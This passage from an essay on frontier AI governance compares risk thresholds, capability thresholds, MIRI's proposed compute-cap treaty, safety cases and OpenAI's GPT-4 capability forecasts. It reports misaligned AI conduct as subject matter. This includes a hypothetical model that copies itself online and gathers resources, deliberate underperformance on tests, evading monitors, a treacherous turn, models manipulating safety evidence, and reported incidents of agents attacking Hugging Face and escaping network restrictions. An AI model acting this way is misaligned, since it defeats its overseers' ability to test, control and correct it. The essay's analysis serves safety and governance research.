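Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out the first approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people counts as five expected deaths. Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on the risk they will accept, and the table shows some of the limits Koessler and colleagues collected.

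| Activity | What the limit counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 × N people | 1 in 100,000 per year, divided by N² |
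| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The aviation and British nuclear limits are hard to compare because the aviation limit applies to failures and the nuclear limits apply to the risk to a person. A passenger who spent 100 hours a year on aircraft that only just met the aviation limit would have a 1 in 10 million chance each year of being on board during such a failure. That is a tenth of the yearly risk that British regulators consider broadly acceptable from a nuclear plant. When the risk is between the two British nuclear figures, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost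 of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

AI developers can't simply copy a number from this table. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the Swiss figures are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Under the Dutch rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. Dutch regulators therefore treat one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each, although the total number of deaths is the same.

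### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set a capability threshold, and then test the model's abilities against that. They do not want a risk estimate alone to decide whether a company releases a model. Someone, ideally a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. The company then maps how an ability could lead to harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

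In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and analysts expect ten groups to attempt one each year. The capability threshold should then be set at the level of ability that would raise each group's chance of success by about 0.01 percentage points. If safeguards stopped nine of the groups from getting any help, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by about 0.1 points. But if 100 groups were trying, the original threshold would allow ten times the permitted increase in risk.

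This reasoning gives a rough value to "significantly", the word on which many of the companies' definitions depend. It also lets a regulator be equally strict about different dangers by measuring the harm from both a cyberattack and a pathogen in deaths or dollars. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

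Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are still too unreliable to decide more than this. Assessors lack past accidents to learn from, and the knowledge they need is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might attack. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of making a biological weapon, so that no single assessor estimates the total. For now, they propose that an estimate above the limit lead to something short of a ban, such as notifying the regulator or running further tests.

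### What a chance of one in a billion would mean

In the LessWrong exchange about InstructGPT, Signer asked for an argument that the probability of disaster was below one in a billion. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths at that limit is:

10^−9 × 8 × 10^9 = 8

This is a strict standard in one respect. If everyone on Earth faced the yearly risk that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, about 8,000 people would die each year. Nanda, who thought that removing risks of around one in a billion brought little benefit, could point out that such a risk to everyone on Earth amounts to about eight expected deaths, and that useful technologies routinely kill more people than that.

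But a limit needs a unit, such as the flight-hour in aviation, and Signer didn't give one. If the limit applies to each training run, then 1,000 runs that only just meet it have a combined chance of disaster of about one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths. Multiplying the chance of disaster by the number of deaths also treats the death of everyone as no worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. The Dutch rule treats it as worse. Extended to eight billion deaths, which its designers surely never intended, the rule would allow a yearly chance of only about 1.6 × 10^−23.

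Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future (a figure that is also invented), a one in a billion chance of extinction means another 1,000 expected lives lost. Estimates of future populations vary so widely that the choice of figure can decide the answer. Because of these future lives, some people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, and then no benefit could justify even a tiny risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that cost-benefit calculations with infinite values tend to produce absurd conclusions.

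The eight deaths also need to be weighed against the model's benefits. If using it would bring forward medical research that saves 100 lives, forbidding the run would be expected to lead to more deaths than it prevented. But the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit, and no one has asked them whether they accept it. To estimate how much benefit should justify a death, shipping regulators looked at aviation and measured its benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of basic scientific advances.

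The largest omission is the chance that the estimate itself is wrong. Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then:

(0.9999 × 10^−9) + (0.0001 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

That is about 100 times the original estimate, or roughly 800 expected deaths instead of eight. Almost all of the increase comes from the chance that the argument is mistaken. Even if the risk were zero when the argument is correct, the chance of a serious mistake would have to be below one in a million to meet Signer's limit. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument about a new kind of software.

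### Whether the probabilities are more than guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor reject any use of such numbers in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability with records of similar events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroids. They argue that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement.

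The results of a 2022 forecasting tournament support them. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone trained in forecasting, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Nobody can tell from past success whom to believe, because even thousands of ordinary forecasts provide almost no evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that an otherwise perfect forecaster who never gave a probability below 1% would need to make around 100 million forecasts before a common scoring rule could reliably detect the error.

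Molly Hickman, of the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagreed in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argued that probabilities complement scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the site that carries Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

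The criticism rules out one in a billion as a test that a model must pass, because no available method can distinguish that figure from one in a million. It is weaker for the risk of cybercrime, which is common enough that analysts have some records to work from. It also applies to capability thresholds, because a company that delays strict precautions until a model can guide a novice has already judged the risk below that level tolerable, even if it hasn't written down a number.

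### How far companies have adopted risk thresholds

The European Union has gone some way towards requiring limits on risk. Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable general-purpose models. According to *AI Act Documents* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act), signatories promise to specify what would make a systemic risk acceptable, and to use these criteria to decide whether to develop, sell or use a model. CSET explains that they must compare their risk estimates with measurable "risk tiers" that are based on the model's abilities and fixed in advance.

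Each developer still chooses how much risk it will accept, so two companies that sign the same code can accept very different amounts. The tiers do make it harder for a company to relax its standards just before a release. Because they describe abilities, they are closer to capability thresholds than to the aviation limit.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the European and Californian rules, applies this approach. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to losses of $1 billion, in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

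But the tiers set no maximum probability. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the High and Critical definitions in the Preparedness Framework. For loss of control, OpenAI describes a middle tier in which the model matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Because of the law, OpenAI also covers manipulation again, which it had removed from its own framework as "persuasion". It still thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests beforehand.

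Other companies have said little more about how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

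These scores measure companies' written promises, not how safely they behave. The standard is also demanding for an industry that cannot yet estimate its risks well. But Stelling and colleagues would accept measurable conditions in words as well as numbers, so the difficulty of calculating probabilities doesn't fully explain the result. For example, a company could say that it would accept no model that let a small group kill thousands of people, and describe the evidence it would need.

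### Danger as a matter of circumstances

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better limit on models would still target the wrong thing. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, one can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying how and where someone will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should click for details, and an honest manager could send the same words. The page behind the link makes the message criminal, but the model never sees that page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones. Filters that scan incoming mail and block known malicious sites work better because they can examine the link.

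Engineers already judge many machines this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on the most advanced AI models instead look for dangers not tied to any one use, such as the ability to evade human control. From the engineers' point of view, Signer's question about InstructGPT is incomplete, because the answer depends on what OpenAI planned to connect the model to.

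Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that safeguards sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful.

The phishing example is persuasive because writing an email was never the hard part of the crime. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons. They say that much of the information is online, and that the obstacles are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them and spreading the result. But the companies' threat models cover these same obstacles. If a model could coach a novice through growing the cells, its ability would matter a great deal, even on Narayanan and Kapoor's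 account of what makes an attack difficult.

A more basic disagreement is about models that might act against their overseers. The argument from circumstances depends on people controlling those circumstances, but a sufficiently capable agent might change them by acquiring money, computers or new permissions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They treat deception as an engineering problem that better detection can address.

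AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that controlling AI systems without aligning them will not be enough and that calling a risk speculative is no reason to give it low priority. The treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do harm, is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because such a model would also do well at the less important work.

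### Marginal risk and its baseline

On this view, a model's danger depends partly on the tools that already exist. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if a hundred websites explain it equally well. In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and many collaborators proposed a framework for judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. The framework also accounts for existing defences. According to AI Snake Oil, they found that models with publicly available weights added little risk by helping people find software flaws automatically, but substantial risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent.

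The finding about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024, not to a model like Astra, which can break into a hardened browser. The method is still useful because it separates what a model can do from the difference its release makes. An assessor who looked only at ability might work hard to stop a chatbot from repeating a textbook while neglecting something new.

Koessler and colleagues explain that marginal risk must be an absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also needs a baseline, which is harder to agree on. A company could compare its model with a world without AI, with its own previous model, or with what its competitors offer.

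The last of these allows companies to raise the risk together. Suppose two companies each promise that no new model will add more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, compared with the best model already available. The chance starts at 1%. One company releases a model that raises it to 1.9%, and the other follows with one that raises it to 2.8%. After six releases the chance is 6.4%, though neither company has broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic moved towards judging risk across the whole industry when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which each company acts recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

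A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would keep the small steps from going uncounted. But once anyone can download a model that guides novices through making a weapon, a second company prevents little additional harm by withholding an equally capable model. A fixed baseline would still count the whole danger against that company. A regulator could use the fixed comparison to measure how dangerous the world has become and the marginal one to estimate what a particular decision would change.

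### When society's defences improve

The harm a model's ability can do may fall even if the ability stays the same. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in software that hospitals use. If the hospitals repair 90 of them before attackers get such a model, the attackers can exploit only the remaining 10. A threshold that was sensible before the repairs may be unnecessarily strict afterwards, so people who emphasise adaptation think it should move.

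Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have searched software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Programmers used the same tools to find and fix their own mistakes, often with better access to the code than attackers had. In biology, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous requests, and governments can track hazardous materials. These measures would work whether or not an attacker used AI.

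Adaptation takes time, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it will be painless. When computer viruses first spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could again give attackers an advantage for a while, especially over schools, hospitals and power grids. They also admit that the American government has a poor record of funding the defences they recommend. A regulator would therefore take a considerable risk by raising a threshold because better defences were possible if nobody had built them. The threshold should also fall if defences weaken.

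This limits the purpose of capability thresholds to buying time. A company that finds a dangerous skill in a model can delay its release while others repair the systems it could attack. In work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions on the leading companies can't keep an ability scarce for long.

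### Released weights

Publishing a model's weights removes much of the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, suspend accounts and limit the tools the model may use. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove the safeguards, train the model further and connect it to whatever they like, and the developer can't take the copies back. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to consider the worst realistic use of the model, even if the intended use is harmless. How bad that use could be depends heavily on what the model can do.

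Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this is another reason to build defences outside the model. That is good advice for phishing, where mail filters already exist and one failure does limited damage. It is less comforting for a new pathogen, because society might have no chance to learn from the first attack.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international group, supports both approaches. It says the boundary of frontier AI shifts with the tools and permissions people give a model. It recommends quick response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it still recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and test for dangerous abilities before deployment.

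## The view that safety must be shown before training

Some researchers would not let a developer start a training run, or move on to a larger one, without first showing that it was safe. This would reverse the burden of proof under a capability threshold, which lets a developer continue until someone detects a dangerous ability. A threshold protects people only if a clear sign of danger appears while there is still time to act, and these researchers doubt that one will. Testing a model before release comes too late if training it was already the dangerous step.

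### MIRI's case for stopping early

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued for this view longest. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares claimed that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

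People who hold this view do not expect developers to learn how to align such a system in time. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers in a model. Engineers don't write its goals into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers also haven't solved easier problems. Users can still get around safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie despite efforts to train this out. The harder problems may appear only when a model is too capable for people to recover from a failure.

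Scher and colleagues rejected the option of continuing for now and pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. A plan to stop just before that point could easily overshoot. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive measures. A model that can do AI research might also find ways to train its successors with less compute, which would weaken any limit on chips. Chips also spread and become harder to track while a pause is delayed.

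They think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such numbers applies here, because nobody can check the 10%. But the argument for reversing the burden of proof requires only a realistic possibility that people could not recover from the first serious failure, so it doesn't depend on that figure.

### The proposed compute caps

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but a limit on training has to apply before anyone can test the model. They therefore propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training compute instead.

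| Training compute | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars | Slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban | People already have copies of many large models; the coalition can't stop them using these but can stop major improvements |
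| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques | Inspectors can watch for progress in algorithms |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Models of this size have so far appeared innocuous |

The EU's extra duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which this treaty would ban training. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and chose low ones because they think a cap that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

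The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) to be moved into monitored facilities. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second. At full speed, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster would struggle to break the main ban.

A cap on compute alone would not stay effective, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. These reductions can be sudden. The transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods, which makes it a much larger intervention than a threshold.

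Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. The halt might last decades. Their possible conditions for ending it include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. This condition may be very hard to meet, because if the hardest problems appear only in models stronger than the treaty allows, researchers would have to build their record of success on easier ones.

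### Safety cases

A more moderate version of the view requires a good argument instead of a proof. Operators in other dangerous industries present a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. It gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the period of use as an example of an acceptable limit, with lower limits for worse catastrophes.

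Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a model is safe, comparing them to reasons why a diamond won't be stolen. An inability argument claims that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, just as an infant couldn't steal the diamond in any circumstances. A control argument claims that the model can't evade its monitoring and isolation, like a robber in jail. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model won't cause a catastrophe even if it is able to, like an honest person who is free to steal the diamond but doesn't. A deference argument relies on the word of a reliable AI adviser, which might one day vouch for another system as the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety.

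They expect developers to move through the arguments in this order as models improve. None of the 16 specific arguments they examined was at once ready to use, strong enough to rely on and applicable to very powerful models. MIRI's staff could take this as support for their position, since requiring a strong safety case would amount to a ban wherever nobody could make one.

### An inability argument, step by step

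The developer begins by listing routes to catastrophe. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, looks for ways a person or the model itself could cause one. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, a model copies itself onto the internet, supports itself there and accumulates money until it has destructive power.

For each route, the red team names an ability the model would need and finds a safe, easier task that also requires it. For the model that supports itself online, the task might be to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. A model that can't do this is unlikely to run a profitable business in secret.

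The developer then tests the model. If it fails, it may still have the ability but need better instructions, or it may be underperforming deliberately. So the developer fine-tunes the model on records of people doing the task. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. But Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers don't fully understand when fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do. For example, fine-tuning might not reveal an ability if the model could do the task in a way that the human examples didn't show.

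The developer also has to leave a margin, because users will find better prompts and tools after release. The developer can test the model on easier versions of each dangerous task to see how far it is from completing the real one. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold margin, but the company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the right size. If the model keeps learning or others can modify it, the developer must either show that the model will stay incapable of the dangerous tasks or keep the weights secure so that the developer can withdraw the model.

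The weakest step in the inability argument is the list of routes. More effort can improve a test, but no test can reveal a route that nobody thought of. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some, and ask only that a red team be about as good at finding routes as the people or models that might use them. Missed routes matter less for a model so weak that it would fail at almost anything difficult, so the argument is most convincing for the models that worry people least. Their example is GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, which they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

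Small doubts also add up. If the argument rests on five independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.99^5, or about 95%. To keep the overall risk below 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe when at least one claim is false must be under about 2%, which may be believable for a weak model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that early safety cases will argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, and that this argument will stop working as models cross dangerous thresholds. It has already stopped working for cyberattacks at OpenAI, which treats Astra as having reached its Critical level. The developer of such a model needs one of the other arguments, and a mistake would now do more harm.

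Before training, the developer has no model to test. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions to use a model, although they thought their method could also help decide whether to continue training one. In practice, the developer can test an earlier model, or pause a run partway and test the unfinished one. The developer would then have to show at each stage that the model is safe enough for the next, rather than show safety all at once before training.

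### What Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for

Anthropic's July 2026 policy says that at each of its thresholds, a frontier developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. It adds that at the threshold for automated research, AI systems may have done much of the safety analysis, so reviewers should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. The argument is due when a model reaches a threshold, which may be long after training began.

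Anthropic's commitment to this standard depends on what its competitors do. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument. If some competitors are close and all of them can make strong arguments, it promises to match their precautions, delaying development if necessary. Anthropic reasons that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Scher and colleagues would agree that stopping alone is dangerous. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and conclude that everyone has to stop.

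In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to avoid rewarding cheating, isolate the model during training and monitor its actions in real time. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this recognition would block further progress. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any of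 them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Giving each reviewer a veto helps guard against a rushed decision, but all of the reviewers would work for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also don't cover pre-training, which uses most of the compute for many models, or how a model is used after training. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. It acknowledged that this slowed releases.

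On 30 November, OpenAI went further in the proposal that also suggested perplexity-based thresholds. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Like MIRI's position, this places the burden of proof on the developer in advance. But OpenAI expects companies to pass these limits one after another, and it did not specify who would enforce them.

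### The case for learning by building

OpenAI's 2022 plan, which dkirmani reposted, assumed the opposite. It called OpenAI's approach "iterative" and "empirical", and said that trying to align highly capable systems shows which methods work. As a small example, it said that some customers found InstructGPT less creative than the original model, which OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. A researcher working only with theory would have been even less likely to notice.

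*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more serious example. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved training and monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for releasing models gradually, and a safety case written beforehand would indeed have left out failures that nobody had imagined. But the earlier tests had also passed a model with unknown faults, as people who distrust trial and error would expect.

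In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, Rob Bensinger reported that MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the idea in OpenAI's 2022 plan of using relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. They strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan, however, because a written plan exposes its assumptions. One commenter on the post objected to relying on trial and error at all, comparing it to dropping a nuclear bomb to learn about treating radiation sickness. The commenter argued that trial and error would be safe only if the method was very unlikely to fail or if clear warnings came first, and thought it suicidal to count on either.

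A bomb is certain to kill people, but most people who looked at InstructGPT expected it to harm very few, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute. OpenAI had nonetheless acknowledged in its plan that if AI changed abruptly, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be useful, and that the weakest models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous.

In August 2026, OpenAI tried a compromise by holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. Under this approach, the developer still learns by building, but has to learn enough from a small model to justify the next one. This works if large models fail in the same ways as small ones, but it would not detect a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

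### What could have satisfied the demand in 2022?

A mathematical proof could not have shown that InstructGPT was safe before it was trained, because nobody had a theory that could derive a trained language model's behaviour from its code and data. The people most sympathetic to requiring such a proof had none to offer either. In the comments on Bensinger's post, someone writing for MIRI said that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment. MIRI had pursued a set of research directions from 2017 and concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly. A rule requiring proof would have stopped InstructGPT and every other large language model, including the harmless ones.

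A safety case was more realistic because OpenAI could have tested GPT-3 for dangerous abilities before fine-tuning it. The results might have supported a limit like Clymer and colleagues' 0.1%, but not a limit of one in a billion.

The compute caps in MIRI's proposed treaty are another way to meet the demand that safety be shown before training, because a small enough run counts as safe under them without further argument. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the treaty, that run would have needed approval from inspectors. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% as much compute, or under about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so OpenAI could have done it without approval.

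But MIRI could choose those caps only because other people had already trained many models of that size and little had gone wrong. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its kind. If MIRI had set a cap in early 2020 just below the leading models of the day, as it did in 2025, the cap would have forbidden GPT-3 unnecessarily. The strict view can therefore allow harmless work, but it relies on experience that people could not have gained under a strict rule.

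### Two kinds of mistake

Both sides accept that a rule will make mistakes, and they disagree about which kind is worse. A false alarm stops a harmless model, and a missed alarm lets a catastrophic one through. Let p be the chance that a run leads to catastrophe, M the cost of a missed alarm and F the cost of a false one. Stopping is better if:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should stop when the risk exceeds 1%. If it is a million times as bad, the limit is about one in a million. People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore still disagree about whether to train it, because they weigh the two errors differently.

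The argument for showing safety before training depends heavily on whether mistakes can be undone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was serious, but OpenAI could rebuild its isolation systems and extend its monitoring afterwards. When another model got past network restrictions in September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Mistakes like these do damage, but people can learn from them. That would be impossible after human extinction, and a company could not recall a stolen model or an engineered virus.

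OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable". People disagree about whether training itself poses such a risk. A halt prompted by a false alarm can also do lasting harm, since people may die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find, and a halt of decades would do far more harm than one of 11 days.

In 2022, OpenAI expected the move from existing systems to much more powerful ones to be "somewhat continuous", which would let small failures warn of large ones. The incidents of 2026 fit that expectation, since they exposed weaknesses while people could still repair them, but they don't show that every later failure will come with a warning. The commenter on Bensinger's post had asked OpenAI to publish predictions that could prove its assumptions wrong, and to set up a procedure for changing course if they did.

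## Whether dangerous ability can be predicted before a model is trained

The rival views on thresholds differ first on whether dangerous abilities can be forecast. If a developer can predict when a model will gain one, it can set a threshold and have safeguards ready. If they arrive without warning, only precautions taken before the training run can help, as MIRI believes. OpenAI made a well-known attempt at prediction with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 along with forecasts it had made before the training run ended.

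### What a scaling law predicts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the model's loss and C is its training compute. Researchers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. Some loss, c, would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model could predict every word of a text. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above c.

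OpenAI fitted this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate.

The loss is an average over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in a million concerns the laboratory skills needed for a biological weapon. A model could go from predicting those tokens badly to predicting them well while its average loss barely changed. A forecast of the loss is therefore of little use for predicting any one dangerous skill.

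OpenAI also tried to forecast a specific ability, using HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in the language Python. It found that pass rates approximately followed another power law:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

The average is over the problems, and α and k are positive constants. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time contributes 2.3 to the average. If more compute halves the 2.3, the pass rate rises to about 32%.

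This time OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training finished. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. The method can't use a pass rate of zero, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, and a small model may never solve a hard problem in any practical number of attempts. This omission hardly matters for a coding test, but it is a serious gap for safety, because small models will often fail at a dangerous task every time.

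Some trends in smaller models even led to the wrong prediction for larger ones. Hindsight Neglect, a task described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), tests whether a model can tell if a bet was worth taking. Someone who pays $10 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $20 has made a bad bet, even if she wins. The examples in the prompt have correct answers but are misleading, because a model can learn from them to judge a bet by its result instead of its odds. Larger models did worse than smaller ones and fell below chance at around 10^22 FLOP. Extending that trend would have led to the prediction that GPT-4 would do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

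### Sudden abilities or misleading scores?

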